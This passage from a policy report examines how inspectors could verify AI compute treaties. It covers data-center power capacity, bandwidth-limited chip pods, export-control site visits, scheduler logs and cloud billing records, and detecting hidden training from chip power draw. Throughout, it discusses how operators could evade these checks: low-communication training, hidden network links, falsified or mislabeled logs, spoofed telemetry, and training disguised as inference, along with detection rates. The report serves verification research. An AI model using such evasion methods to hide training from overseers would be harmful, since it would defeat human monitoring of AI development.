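Such a range is too wide to enforce a cap, but inspectors can use it to test a declaration. A site with a 20-megawatt connection can't be running 100,000 high-end chips. A site with 100 megawatts that declares only 10,000 chips has to explain what the other 80 megawatts or so are for. (Power measured over time may say something about the kind of work the chips are doing, but the size of the connection only sets an upper limit.)

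American export officials already use site capacity in this way. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes guidance that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in May 2025. Under the guidance, sellers of AI chips should be suspicious if a foreign data center can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run them. The guidance also calls for extra scrutiny of sites that can run ten megawatts or more of servers with advanced chips, because such sites could give companies in countries of concern a lot of computing power for training.

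An operator gives away little by declaring the rough size of a large site. The exact number and type of chips are less public, but they are hard to hide from suppliers and builders, and a rival can't use this information to copy a model.

Outside observation works less well when someone is hiding a data center. Scher and Thiergart warn that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data center from any other kind, and may not even distinguish a data center from another industrial building. Wasil and colleagues note that a builder could make detection harder still by building underground, pumping the heat into a lake, or putting the data center inside a power plant. Scher and Thiergart think searching for secret sites may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter, but they would rather rely on tracking the chips.

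### What the cables show

Inspectors who have counted the chips still don't know whether the chips could work together on a large training run. Tracing the cables can help them find out, because training moves far more data between groups of chips than inference does.

In the most common arrangement, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of the training data. At each step, a group calculates a gradient, a list of corrections with one number for every weight. The groups then average their gradients so that all copies of the model stay identical. Each group must therefore send and receive about as much data as the whole model contains. A group that is only answering users receives their text and sends back the model's replies.

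Scher and Thiergart compare the two with figures from Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Meta mostly trained it in groups of 128 H100 chips, with one copy of the model per group and about 6.2 seconds per step. At two bytes for each number in the gradient, each group had to send:

405 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second

and receive as much back. For inference, they estimate that a group of the same size could read about 40,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, that comes to:

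40,000 × 17 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 85 kilobytes per second

Training in this way needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic. Scher and Thiergart propose to exploit the difference by dividing a data center into "pods" of, say, 128 chips. Links within a pod would stay at 400 gigabits per second or more, while links to anything outside it would carry only one megabit per second. The pods could still serve text, but they couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could verify this by looking at the network equipment and watching it with cameras, without access to any code, data or weights.

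The limit is so low because researchers have found ways to train with less communication. In one approach, each group of chips takes many training steps on its own before exchanging updates with the others. In experiments on small models, groups could take at least 100 steps between exchanges with little loss of quality. Other researchers compressed gradients by a factor of 117 when adjusting a finished model. Scher and Thiergart assume that an evader could combine the two methods and cut traffic by a factor of 100 with each, which would reduce it from 131 gigabytes to 13.1 megabytes per second. The limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) per second would still slow the evader's run by a factor of about 100.

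These numbers are illustrative, and the margin is thinner than the factor of 1.5 million suggests. If someone found another hundredfold saving, training traffic would fit almost exactly under the limit. Inspectors could respond by tightening the limit, since text compresses well and needs much less than 17 bits per token. They might also have to account for pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds a few layers of the model and passes intermediate results to the next. The example calculation leaves out this method, which has an advantage when bandwidth is scarce.

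Loading a model into a pod is also difficult, because Llama would take about 75 days over a one-megabit link. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a physical switch that opens a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheat could use that window to average the copies of a model in different pods. But at Llama's speed, each pod would have taken about 28,000 training steps on its own by then, and the longest interval between averages in the experiments they cite was 500 steps, so the window looks fairly safe against ordinary training for now.

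The link limit looks less safe against reinforcement learning, where much of the work is generating trial answers. Many pods could write answers and send them out as text, one pod could use them to adjust the weights, and all the pods could load the new version at the next opening. The delay would make this less efficient, but the link limit wouldn't prevent it. Scher and Thiergart designed their scheme for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and they acknowledge that later stages may need their own rules.

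A cheating operator might also add a link that inspectors don't know about. An ordinary Ethernet cable carries at least a gigabit per second, and even a hidden radio as fast as a 5G phone could make distributed training practical. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The bandwidth limit might also leave honest operators too little capacity for images and video.

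### What the cables give away

A detailed network map could be useful to a competitor. Since a model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it, the number of chips joined by fast links limits the size of the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a group of 16 can hold at most 640 billion weights at two bytes each. Llama's 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes, too much for a server with eight H100s. Operators plan their networks around the models they expect to run, so a competitor may find clues about a planned model in the wiring of an unfinished hall.

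The pattern of link speeds can reveal how the operator divides a model among chips. Chips that share the work of a single layer exchange data constantly and need the fastest links, while groups that hold separate copies of the model can use slower ones. An experienced engineer could make a reasonable guess at the division from the sizes of these groups. The network design may itself be valuable. Google, for example, develops its own AI chips and the optical switches that connect them.

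How much a rival would gain is uncertain. The ceiling on model size doesn't establish the actual size, because an operator may run several small models in a large group or store each weight in less than two bytes. Many operators buy standard racks, and the manufacturer's catalog lists the size of the fastest-connected group of chips in those. Operators that design their own networks have the most to lose.

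A coarse map could show the number and type of chips in each group, the maximum speed of the links within the group, and the maximum speed of the links leaving it. It would omit most of the sensitive detail, including the pattern of connections inside the group, the switch settings, and how the operator assigns work to the chips. The speeds should be the highest that the installed equipment allows, because technicians can change a software limit after the inspectors leave.

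For a hall divided into pods with slow outside links, this map would probably satisfy both sides. Inspectors need to know how many chips are in each pod and what passes through its wall, so they can check every outgoing cable without examining the wiring inside. This resembles a centrifuge hall, where inspectors examine the pipes while casings hide the machines. The number of chips per pod could still indicate the size of the operator's model, but if the agreement set one standard number for everyone, it would reveal nothing about a particular company.

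A coarse map is much less useful for a hall in which fast links connect all the chips. The operator can disclose "10,000 chips, 400 gigabits per second throughout" without revealing much, but inspectors learn only that a large training run is possible. To show that none took place, the operator would have to provide evidence about the jobs it ran, which is more sensitive. Operators can keep their job records private by accepting less flexible hardware, but those that want to switch freely between training and inference may be unwilling to do so.

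### American site visits abroad

The closest existing practice comes from export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to many countries, and it has sometimes asked foreign buyers to accept American inspectors in return for easier access to the chips.

In October 2024, BIS created a "validated end user" program for data centers, which let approved foreign operators import chips without a separate license for each shipment. The rule (Federal Register, 2024) required applicants to agree to on-site reviews by American officials, partly to catch operators that misused the computing power or diverted it to others. Reviewers could check whether an operator was meeting the conditions of its approval, which might include taking security measures, keeping out people who work for certain countries or companies, or limiting how much computing power it sold them.

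Applicants to the Validated End-User program had to disclose much more than a count of chips. They had to list their current and potential customers, unless the law or other exceptional circumstances prevented it. They also had to explain their network architecture, their security and staff access plans, and how much computing power each kind of use required. Approved operators then had to report twice a year. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*, the reports covered the chips in stock, when they arrived, how the operator was using its computing power, and what each customer did with its share.

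An inspector enforcing a cap on chips would need only the inventory. The American program asked for customer information because its purpose was to keep computing power from particular users, so it was closer to a ban on certain uses. It was also one-sided, in that a foreign operator disclosed its records to a government whose own companies might be its competitors, and received chips in exchange. Two rival states inspecting each other would have no such benefit to offer, and each would have secrets to protect, so they would probably insist on tighter limits on disclosure.

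The program has probably ended. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide limits on chip exports and added "universal" and "national" versions of the validated end user program (Census Bureau, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, 2025). The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), by the investment writer Michael Gayed, reports that the 2026 rule also removed the validated end user framework for data centers. The 2026 rule's official summary doesn't mention the 2024 program, although the rule does amend the part of the regulations that contained it.

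Another plan for site visits never got beyond a draft. Early in 2026, the US Commerce Department considered requiring permits for AI chip exports to any country, with stricter conditions for larger purchases. Fudan University researchers, working from leaked details, wrote that the lowest tier covered fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. EMSNow's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* reported that foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 would have needed assurances from their governments. The technology site 3DTested reported that medium-sized buyers would have had to let American authorities inspect their sites. The department withdrew the draft in March, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported, and an official said that any discussions had been preliminary.

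Current American policy makes companies do more of the checking. The November rule requires a license to supply chips to a foreign data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers and chip exporters have to investigate who their customers are and who owns them. Under a separate rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026), the Chinese recipient is expected to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. Individual licenses can impose stricter terms. Morgan Lewis notes that the administration promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" when it authorized exports to some Middle Eastern countries.

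The November rule also makes network links legally significant. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new license requirement applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance," an official measure of chip speed. Figures in a Pillsbury summary of a chip tariff put Nvidia's H200 between 14,000 and 17,500 units, so the threshold equals roughly 700 to 860 of those chips.

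An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several buildings. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains, the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers," meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Warehouses with the same chips can therefore fall above or below the threshold depending on how their owner has connected them. Enforcing the rule will require some knowledge of the network, although a coarse map of the links between sites might be enough.

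### Separate buildings for AI

Inspection conflicts with secrecy partly because a data center may also hold computers the agreement doesn't cover. Scher and Thiergart recommend that AI chips not share a data center with general-purpose computers. If they share one, a bank's or hospital's servers fall under the same cameras and door checks. The evidence is also harder to interpret, because inspectors can't tell how much of the site's electricity goes to AI.

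Scher and Thiergart also advise keeping AI chips off military bases. An inspector who has to cross a base to reach a data hall may see things that have nothing to do with AI, which gives the host a good reason to refuse the visit. Scher and Thiergart estimate that countries could separate AI chips from both military sites and general-purpose computing within one or two years. They suggest gathering the chips in a few monitored data centers, where companies and individuals could still own them and use them remotely.

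Separation would be easiest in new buildings. Cloud companies often want AI chips close to the ordinary servers that store their customers' data, and moving either costs money. The November export rule may still push some operators toward separation. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the computing power that serves customers based in China and the other restricted countries separate from the rest.

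If an agreement exempts military AI, a state can house it in a separate hall so that inspectors can examine the civilian chips without seeing the military ones. But the state could also run a forbidden training job in the exempt hall. If the agreement covers military AI, inspectors must enter that hall too, and the host will want to hide almost everything except the number of chips and the speed of the cables leaving it.

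## Reading job scheduling records

When fast links connect all the chips in a hall, inspectors can't tell from the cables whether a large training run took place. They need a record of what the chips did. The scheduler already keeps one, which operators use to allocate machines and trace faults.

### What the scheduler writes down

Many research clusters schedule jobs with Slurm. According to its maintainer, SchedMD, Slurm keeps one main entry for each job and further entries for the steps within it, and an administrator can see all users' entries. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's copy of the manual lists nearly 60 fields, many of them about processors and memory. The fields that matter to an inspector are the user, the job's name, the machines it used, when it started and ended, and how it ended.

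Microsoft Research's *philly-traces* includes a complete sample record from Philly, a system on which Microsoft's product groups trained models. At 1:11 a.m. on October 7, 2017, someone submitted a job. Half a minute later the scheduler gave it all eight chips in machine m47, where it ran for 74 seconds and stopped. It restarted seven seconds later on machine m412, ran for almost 54 hours and ended with the status "Pass." Short codes replace the names of the user and the group. An inspector can calculate from this entry that the job used about 429 chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip used for one hour), but a rival can also guess from it that something went wrong on the first machine.

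| Field | Rules it helps to check | What else it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| User or account | Banned uses, by showing whom to question | Size of each team; identity of customers |
| Job name | Approved models and size of training runs, if the name is honest | Project names; methods under trial |
| Chips requested | Size of training runs | Scale of each experiment |
| Start and end times | Size of training runs | Pace of work; likely release dates |
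| Restarts | Size of training runs, by linking the pieces of one run | Failure rates |
| Exit status | Size of training runs, by helping to tell training from inference | Which experiments the staff gave up |
| Machine assignment | Cap on chips, by showing whether the log covers every machine; size of training runs | How the operator divides its network among jobs |

The log is most useful for checking the size of training runs. It adds little to a physical count when checking a cap on chips. It is least useful for detecting banned uses, because a job that runs a chatbot for a month appears as one entry, whatever the chatbot's users ask.

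It also can't show which model a job ran. *OmniPilot* (2026), a paper on software that advises people how to run language models efficiently, describes an attempt to learn from about 500,000 jobs in a Slurm database. The database held each job's utilization and how it ended, but not the model, the number format or how fast it produced text. The developers could identify only 903 jobs that looked like runs of vLLM, a common program for serving language models. Other jobs may also have served models, but the developers couldn't tell from the records. They chose not to search the scripts that users submitted with their jobs, for privacy reasons.

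### A compliant run that looks too large

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 operations, and an operator trains a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, and the run achieves 40 percent of that:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations

The run is well within the limit. But the operator keeps its utilization secret and reveals only that the run took 43.2 million chip-hours. From this the inspector can calculate what the chips would have done at full speed:

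43.2 million × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations

That is a ceiling, and it is above the limit. The operator has complied but can't show it without saying something about its utilization.

If the operator refused to disclose anything, it would have to stop training after 58 days, when the ceiling reaches 10^26. At its real utilization, the treaty would allow about 145 days, so the operator would lose 60 percent of the training it is entitled to.

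The operator doesn't have to give its exact utilization, though. The limit is 64 percent of the unrounded ceiling, so the operator only has to show that its utilization stayed below 64 percent. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) assumes 34 percent for a large run, so a rival would learn little from hearing that the figure was under 64. The inspector would still need a way to check the claim, which the log doesn't provide.

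The ceiling also depends on the number format. Many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If 10^15 is the 16-bit speed and the inspector can't rule out 8-bit training, the ceiling doubles to about 3.1 × 10^26. The operator must then show either which format it used or that it stayed below 32 percent of the higher speed.

Most data centers monitor GPU utilization, but this doesn't measure how many operations the chips complete. Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues found an average GPU utilization of 52 percent on Philly in *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019). They warned that the counter showed only whether any part of a chip was busy, so the chips' real use was lower. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports median GPU utilization of 97 percent in one cluster and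 99 percent in another at Acme, a data center at Shanghai AI Laboratory. A finer counter showed the chips' processing units were active only about 40 percent of the time, and even that counter doesn't measure completed operations. An inspector who took the 99 percent at face value would accuse the operator in the example of breaking the treaty.

Restarts cause another discrepancy. When a training job fails, it goes back to its last checkpoint and repeats the lost work. An early Acme model with 104 billion weights lost a good deal of progress this way. The chip-hours include the repeated work, although it adds nothing to the finished model. Baker and colleagues treat such duplicated operations as a problem for anyone counting computation. A treaty would have to specify whether duplicated operations count toward the limit.

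### What published logs have revealed

Several companies have published months of scheduler records, which researchers call traces, so that others can design better schedulers. The companies first removed or disguised whatever they considered too sensitive. A rival with the full log could therefore learn more than the published traces reveal.

Jeon and colleagues studied 96,260 Philly jobs from 75 days in late 2017. About 31 percent failed or were stopped by their users, and these jobs used about 55 percent of the chip time. The jobs that users stopped made up only 13.5 percent of the total but used 38 percent of the chip time. Many were presumably experiments that someone had watched for a long time before giving up. The trace doesn't record why users stopped them, but a competitor with the job names might be able to guess.

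Microsoft gave each product group its own share of the chips, and the public version of its job scheduling records keeps a code for every group and user. Anyone can use these codes to count how many people in a group were training models and follow how their chip use changed from week to week.

To find out why jobs failed, Jeon and colleagues also read the messages that the training programs printed. For about 2,500 jobs, these messages showed how the model's error fell over time. About three-quarters of the jobs that finished had come within 0.1 percent of their best result after 40 percent of their passes through the data. A developer could save a lot of money with this information, but an inspector enforcing a cap doesn't need it. An agreement could give inspectors the scheduler's log and exclude everything the programs print.

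Other AI developers have studied these traces closely. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) compares Philly with four clusters at the Chinese company SenseTime, whose jobs used about twice as many chips on average. It also reports that Philly jobs were much sparser in the first two months of the trace than later, and behaved differently. The Shanghai researchers could compare their own median GPU utilization with 48 percent at Microsoft and 4 percent at the Chinese company Alibaba.

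The Acme trace reveals more about how a developer builds language models. It covers six months of 2023 and two clusters with a total of 4,704 chips. In the cluster called Kalos, pretraining accounted for 3.2 percent of jobs and 94.0 percent of chip time. Evaluation, which means testing unfinished models, accounted for 92.9 percent of jobs and 0.8 percent of chip time. In the other cluster, Seren, pretraining accounted for 69.5 percent of chip time. Staff also used Seren to fine-tune models and to build models that handle more than text.

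The researchers sorted the jobs by department and by details such as job names. Shanghai AI Lab's public version, *AcmeTrace*, replaces users' names with codes but keeps each job's type and real dates. An outsider can add up the chip time for each type and see how the laboratory divided its computing between pretraining and later stages. A leading developer would probably guard the equivalent figures closely today, because rivals would like to know how much of its computing goes into reinforcement learning.

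The Acme trace also shows that about 40 percent of jobs failed, and that completed jobs used only 20 to 30 percent of the computing resources. Hardware and storage faults caused 11 percent of the failures but accounted for 82 percent of the chip time used by failed jobs. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025), which draws on the Acme, Philly and SenseTime traces, reports that up to half of jobs end early. Some of this is normal in the field, so a high failure rate may embarrass an operator less than the operator fears. The causes of failure and the time lost to each are more useful than the rate itself to a competitor planning a cluster.

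These records can also expose customers. A trace from Alibaba covers two weeks of August 2023 on a cluster of more than 800 servers. Alibaba disguised the identities of users and tenants but left in the kind of model each job was training, such as GPT or LLaMA, and when the job started and ended. Someone who already knew when a customer was training could look for a matching job and learn how many chips it used.

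### How Google disguised its records

In 2011, Google published 29 days of records from a cluster of more than 11,000 machines. The jobs ran Google's internal services on ordinary servers, so personal privacy was a minor concern. Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein (2012), in *Obfuscatory obscanturism*, explain that the company worried mainly about business secrets. A competitor that knew how fast Google's systems ran would have a target. For example, when Google announced that it had finished a standard sorting test in 68 seconds, Yahoo roughly matched the time within a year. A competitor that knew which parts Google depended on could also bid up their price.

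Google replaced user and job names with codes generated with a secret key. The same job name always produced the same code, so researchers could still tell when a job ran again. Google also replaced software versions with rank numbers, so versions 2.4, 2.6 and 3.0 appeared as 1, 2 and 3. It divided each machine's capacity by that of the largest machine and rounded the results.

Google protected sensitive information most effectively by leaving it out. It released records from only one of its many clusters to hide the size of its fleet, and it chose an older cluster without unusual hardware. It also made sure that no especially sensitive service, such as advertising, dominated the cluster.

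Rescaling turned out to be weak protection. Many programs use exactly one processor core, so a chart of processor use has a spike at one core, whatever units the company uses. Readers who find the spike can convert everything else. Reiss and colleagues could still see it after rounding to the nearest fifth of a core. Adding random noise doesn't help much either, because readers can average it out over similar tasks. Reiss and colleagues recognized that rescaling would probably fail for processor use, but released the data anyway.

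Times can also reveal which service a coded name refers to. A reader who knew the date of a Gmail outage could look for a service that crashed that day and identify it as Gmail. Google nevertheless kept the real times in its trace, which begins at 7 p.m. on Sunday, May 1, 2011 (Wilkes and Reiss, *ClusterData2011 2*). By contrast, according to *cluster-trace-gpu-v2020* (2021), Alibaba shifted all the times in a 2020 AI trace by a constant amount, which hid the dates but kept the weekday and the hour.

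### Whether an inspector could use disguised records

Researchers want data that is typical, while inspectors need data that is complete. This changes which disguises are acceptable.

Replacing names with codes would do little to hinder an inspector enforcing a cap, who needs to recognize the pieces of a long run but not to know who ran it. Fewer than 5 percent of Acme's jobs lasted more than a day, partly because pretraining kept failing and restarting, so a single training run could appear as many entries. Google's stable codes would link these entries if the staff kept the same job name. A cheat could choose a new name after each restart, so the inspector should also add up the computing used by all large jobs, regardless of name. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer's total computing is an upper bound on any single job within it.

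Rescaling the chip counts in scheduling records makes no sense in an inspection. If "1.0" could mean 2,000 chips or 20,000, the inspector can't check compliance with the limit. Inspectors will often have counted the chips already, and then they can undo the rescaling in a minute, so it doesn't hide the real numbers.

Rounding is much more promising. If the operator reports 43 million chip-hours instead of 43.2 million, the ceiling changes by less than half a percent. Rounding the start and end of a 90-day run to the nearest day changes its length by about 1 percent at most. To compare the log with other measurements, such as power use, the inspector would need more precise times and the real dates. Alibaba's constant shift would hinder this comparison until the inspector worked out its size.

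Inspectors couldn't accept records from just one cluster, as Google's readers did, because a violation could be in any of the others. But they might let the operator leave out small jobs. In Kalos, jobs on 256 or more chips took over 96 percent of the chip time. If the same were true of a hall with 20,000 chips, all the smaller jobs together could use at most 1.7 million chip-hours over 90 days, or about 6 × 10^24 operations. Even if they all belonged to one secret run, it would reach only 6 percent of the limit.

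The operator could therefore list its large jobs and give one total for the rest. That would hide most of its experiments and tests, including how many it ran and how many it abandoned. How well this works depends on the mix of jobs in the hall. In Alibaba's 2020 cluster, single-chip jobs took more than 68 percent of the chip time, so the same cutoff would leave most of the computing unexplained.

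Even this shortened log would show the size and timing of the operator's biggest runs. A rival who saw that a run on 20,000 chips had ended in June could expect a new model in the following months. Handing over the log a few months late would make it less useful to the rival, but inspectors would also take longer to discover a violation.

### Billing records at cloud companies

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which keep their own records of what each customer used. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of several to find out what they collect:

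| Type of record | Do providers already collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Much of it |
| Type of hardware and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and network traffic across the cluster | Yes, for maintenance | Customers could alter their jobs to mislead, probably at some cost in speed |
| Activity inside each server, such as how busy the chips are | Some do | As above |
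| Code, data and training settings | No; providers generally can't inspect them | Not applicable |

A bill for chip-hours, like a scheduler log, gives the inspector an upper limit on the work done but doesn't show utilization. It may overstate the work more than a log does, since a developer can reserve chips for a month and leave some of them idle. But the bill is better evidence than the developer's own log, because the developer can't edit it and both the developer and the cloud provider have a financial interest in getting it right.

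A developer could get around the limit by training part of a model with one provider and continuing with another, so that no single provider's bill would show a run above the threshold. Heim and colleagues suggest recording the rate of computing as well as the total. The 20,000 chips in the example can perform up to 2 × 10^19 operations a second, and a provider would know that on the first day of the contract.

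Billing records are sensitive because they show which companies are building AI and how fast their spending is growing. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could see high-level figures on request, while the details stay confidential unless needed for enforcement or a court case. A rival government might prefer to work with account codes and ask for an account holder's name only when a total looked wrong.

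The bill is least useful for the biggest developers, where it matters most, because several of them run their own data centers or have close ties to the cloud company that serves them. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing that a company supplies to itself, but the records would then come from that company rather than an independent business.

### The operator writes the log

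An operator's administrators control the scheduler's database and could change it. The operator's staff also choose the job names, so they could call a training run "evaluation" without having to alter the database later. Some machines may not appear in the records. Google left out computers permanently assigned to particular users or purposes, and Acme's trace doesn't cover the separate cluster on which the laboratory served its models.

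Logs also contain honest mistakes that could look like cheating. Some Philly entries have no start or end time, possibly because of logging errors. Google's staff found faults in their own monitoring when they checked the trace before releasing it. Acme's documentation defines a job's duration as the time from start to end, but in both sample entries from Kalos it also includes the time the job spent waiting. One of those jobs ran on 64 chips for eight seconds, and including the wait more than doubles its recorded chip time. For a 90-day run the difference would be trivial, but an inspector who didn't know about it could waste days on the discrepancies.

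Inspectors can catch careless falsification with arithmetic. Over 90 days, 20,000 chips provide 43.2 million chip-hours, and the operator should be able to account for each one as job, repair or idle time. If jobs have exclusive use of their chips, as they did on Philly, the same chip can't appear in two jobs at once. These checks only work if the log includes machine assignments.

Failures can also help expose a false label. When one chip breaks down in a large training run, the whole job usually stops and restarts from a checkpoint. An inference service runs many separate copies of a model, so if one fails, the others can keep running. If the log shows 10,000 chips repeatedly stopping together on a job that the operator calls inference, the inspector should ask why. But a competitor could use the same restart times to learn how reliable the cluster is.

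Some operators now hold much more detailed records that inspectors could compare with the log. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a system that continuously traces training on a cluster of more than 10,000 chips and slows the work by less than 2 percent. Forging traces that agreed with a false log would be harder than forging the log alone. But the traces show how a training program divides its work among the chips, so operators would resist handing them over.

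An operator that cheats carefully could still produce a consistent log. It could record a forbidden training run as three months of inference, with the right number of chips and invented faults. Baker and colleagues would therefore compare the declared work with a total that inspectors estimate themselves, for instance from power meters, but they list estimating utilization as an unsolved problem. The operator could also give inspectors a commitment to the log each day, which would stop it from rewriting old entries once it learned what they suspected, but not from writing false entries in the first place.

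## Identifying workloads from a chip's power draw

The current a chip draws depends on what it is doing, even if the operator falsifies its logs. An inspector can measure that current with a sensor clamped around a power cable, without reading the operator's files or trusting its software. This helps with two of the checks described by Baker and colleagues: whether chips declared as running inference really did so (1A), and whether they did anything else (2A).

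### The rhythm of training

Each training step has three phases. The forward pass runs the model on a batch of data. The backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, calculates how each weight should change. The optimizer update then changes the weights. This mostly involves moving numbers in and out of memory, so the arithmetic units do little work and the chip's power draw briefly dips.

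Inference needs only the forward pass and has two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and spends much of its time waiting for memory. On a busy server, requests start and finish at irregular moments, so the power draw rises and falls irregularly.

Training on thousands of chips adds a slower rhythm, because the chips all pause together to exchange results, roughly once a second. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes equipment to protect the electricity grid from these swings, puts the drop during a pause at about 80 percent for Nvidia's H100 chip. A job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. (By contrast, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, describe a spike in power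 during the exchange. A regular cycle would be useful to an inspector either way.)

The usual sensor for a single chip is a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that fits around a cable. When the current in the cable changes, so does its magnetic field, which produces a small voltage in the loop. A steady current produces no voltage. The coil has no data connection to the chip, so it can't copy weights or code, but attackers have used similar signals to learn about a model's design.

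### Recognizing training on a single chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a coil around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces at ten million readings a second. The traces covered 17 language models, each with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Each language model ran ten times in inference and ten times in each of three kinds of training.

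For each trace, a program calculated 30 features, mostly describing which frequencies were strong. It first classified the work as AI or not, and then classified AI work as training or inference. Gargiulo and Kulp fitted the program to some of the models and tested it on others, and it was right 97 percent of the time.

Keeping only one reading in 256 hardly changed the accuracy, because most of the useful signal lay below about 20,000 cycles a second. An agreement could therefore specify a much slower sensor than the one in the experiment, which would give inspectors less detail to misuse.

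Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces in which they disguised training as inference in four ways. To imitate an operator who invents a new disguise, they tested the program on each disguise after fitting it only to the other three. For three of the four, it still detected at least 99 percent of the training. For the other, detection varied from 48 to 88 percent, depending on the model. An extra rule raised this to at least 98 percent, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for that disguise, so the higher figure doesn't measure how well the program would detect a new one. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

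An inspector could instead use measurements that the chip already makes. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that uses nine of these, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. (Rahman works at MIRI.) Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop model to the B200, a data center chip. The program distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. When it was fitted to eight of the chip types and tested on the ninth, it was right more than 99 percent of the time.

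Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the program in response. The program detected more than 99 percent of disguised training that used several chips in one server, even when it had not encountered the disguise before. The hardest cases were on single chips, where the person hiding the training knew exactly how an earlier version of the program worked. The improved program detected 43 to 87 percent of those.

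The program misclassified about 3 percent of the readings from honest work as training. In a hall where 10,000 chips were all running inference, it could wrongly flag about 300 chips at any moment. Inspectors could demand stronger evidence before acting, but would then miss more real training.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that the chip's own telemetry protects privacy because it contains no weights, training data or settings. But the operator controls the software that reports the telemetry, and could send false readings or replay old ones. The researchers accept this, and say their results hold only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering. Such hardware doesn't exist yet, according to a paper on power and hidden computation by Tom Kimpson and two colleagues (discussed below). A coil avoids this problem because it belongs to the inspector, but someone has to fit one to each monitored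 chip and keep the operator from interfering with it.

### Comparing the current with recordings of declared work

Both of those programs learned from examples of training. An inspector who uses one has to hope that the examples resemble whatever the operator might try. Scher and Thiergart suggested an alternative: record the work that the operator is allowed to do, and treat anything different as suspicious. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this with a coil on one H200. The method works as follows:

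1. The operator declares every workload that the chip will run. In the experiment there were three: prefill, decode and idle.
2. The inspector records the current while the chip does each of them. A program learns from these recordings to score how unusual any new five-second stretch is.
3. The inspector makes a second set of recordings of declared work and uses them to set a threshold, at the score that only 5 percent of the stretches exceed.
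4. The inspector then watches the chip continuously. An alarm starts when three out of five consecutive stretches, each beginning a second after the last, score above the threshold.

The program needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current, including ordinary training and training hidden in five ways. The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the stretches that contained training, hidden or not. It wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of the decode stretches on the test day and 0.1 percent of the idle ones.

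Kimpson also tried the method as a continuous monitor on that day's recordings, which contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared inference. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and the monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. For 47 of them, an alarm was already on when the episode began, and Kimpson counted these as detected only if the monitor had been mostly quiet between episodes in that recording.

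The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. That half hour was all decode, with no prefill, and it produced no alarms, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about six false alarms an hour during decode. Even at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a hall of 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. Inspectors would probably have to respond only when many chips raised an alarm together. That seems reasonable for catching a large training run, but an experiment on one chip can't show how well it would work.

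An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. When the chip ran ordinary scientific calculations that were not on the list, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which obliges inspectors to ask questions but doesn't prove a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from its declaration.

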